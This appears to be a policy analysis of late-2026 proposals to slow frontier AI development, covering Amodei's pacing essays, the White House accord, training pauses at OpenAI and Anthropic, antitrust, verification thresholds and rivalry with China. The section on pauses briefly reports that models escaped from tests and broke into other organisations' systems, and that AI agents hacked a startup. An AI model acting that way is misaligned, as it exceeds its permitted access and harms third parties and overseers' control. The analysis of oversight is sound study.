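According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the proposals for China have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

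Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Republic World reports in *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He also promised to give independent evaluators access to OpenAI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. Neither is known to have promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

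On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company develops AI, which may be why Meta could sign.

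### What the companies had done by December

| Company | Joint slowdown | Embedded evaluators | Its own halts and delays in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Promised | Held back Mythos, delayed its next model |
| OpenAI | Endorsed it | Promised | Paused training twice, held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed it | No known promise | None known |
| xAI | Endorsed it | No known promise | None known |
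| Meta | Implied it was unnecessary | No known promise | Delayed a Muse model |

Anthropic may have begun to act on its promise about evaluators. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would depend on Anthropic for about $200 million a year, whereas a bank supervisor works for the state. The commentary also questions the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

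There is less evidence about OpenAI's evaluators. By early December no embedded evaluator was known to have published findings on either company.

Coordination among developers had barely begun. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If the companies had agreed on common limits after September, OpenAI would at least have known what its rivals had promised.

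### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

During 2026 both companies discovered that their models had escaped from tests or broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped any work on its Astra model that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

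In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI calls these decisions "pacing" in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says it takes them when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

Anthropic announced its main delay on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays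 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

None of these pauses depended on what a rival did, and OpenAI paused mainly in response to its own problems. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not resume their work until it met the company's requirements, Business Today reports in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not ask Anthropic or Google to stop at the same time. It restarted when it was satisfied with its own systems.

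Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. This is closer to voluntary restraint, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its weights, since their theft would erase much of its lead.

In the three-company example, no company would slow down alone, but both companies did so in practice. A short pause probably sets a developer back much less than an open-ended slowdown, and it also benefits the developer itself. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems a second time could face lawsuits, tougher regulators and the loss of customers. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it may be right, but carrying on could have hurt it more.

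The pauses show that a developer can stop a major training run for days or weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a limit when its own systems seemed to be working well and only a rival's had problems.

### Competition law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement, because customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei acknowledges this problem and wants the US government to grant an exemption so that developers can discuss limits.

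*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture, arguing that pacing would protect established developers from start-ups and from open models, which anyone can download. An antitrust exemption could reduce this danger if it let companies agree on safety tests and waiting periods but not on prices or customers, and if officials could see their discussions. It would still favour the current leaders if the waiting periods kept companies in the same relative positions.

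Separate company policies that depend on what rivals do, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, probably carry less legal risk than a signed pledge, but they don't settle who goes first. A law would avoid both problems, because companies can obey the same rule without making an agreement with each other. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. In November he asked Congress for risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

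### Verifying a slowdown

Amodei compares his proposed speed limit with the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests illustrates the problem. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not.

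A pledge could limit computing power, but Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs. Altman and Brockman instead proposed capability thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

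OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one-fifth has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score means better prediction. A pledge might forbid developers from going below 5 until they can reliably monitor what their models are doing.

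Companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. Perplexity could also miss abilities that a model gains after pretraining, such as hacking. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity over time, which is a useful start, but outsiders would still have to trust the figures.

Embedded evaluators could run the tests themselves. They could also see whether a training run had started early, which would raise *d*, the chance of catching a cheat. Outsiders currently can't check even Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins.

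### Shareholders

Anthropic published its September essay while preparing to go public, reportedly at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was also winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

If a delay lowered the share price of a company worth $2 trillion by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $20 billion. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, but investors can still sell their shares.

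The listing also makes some claims more credible. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is better evidence than an essay. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

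### Rivals and governments that refuse

A slowdown among American developers would leave out Chinese developers and probably Meta. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay in pretraining pushed back everything after it by six weeks, it would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China.

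Amodei wants to protect the lead over China with chip controls, tighter security and measures against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. But *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing because it fears catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. Their equations support this, since widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises how harmful a catastrophe must be for the laggard to pause from 3.56 to 3.93. A larger lead could still give the leader more time for safety work, but it makes the laggard less willing to join a pause.

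The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This response was predictable because the plan called for chip controls.

Trump rejected a slowdown too and called fear of AI a "hoax". Even a voluntary pledge would need his administration to support the antitrust exemption and lead the international work that the July letter requested. The companies could ask Congress to act instead, but he can veto a bill.

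### How much the pledges cost

*Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier promise by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never will. This is a fair criticism of any promise that needs unanimous support. But the condition also makes the promise safe to sign, as in the three-company example. Observers can tell sincere signatories from cynical ones by what they do to bring in the last rival, or by whether they accept any disadvantage before it joins.

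Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The company also moved 100 employees who could have worked on the next model. But it released new models in September and November, so the delay did not interrupt current sales.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but considers its best practices "woefully inadequate". If that is right, rivals could match everything Anthropic does and still build something they can't control.

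Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and for now Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. For a company that trained four such models a year, the voluntary rule would apply for 56 days and a 60-day rule for 240. A 90-day rule would apply for 360 days, so the company could hardly ever use its newest model to build the next one.
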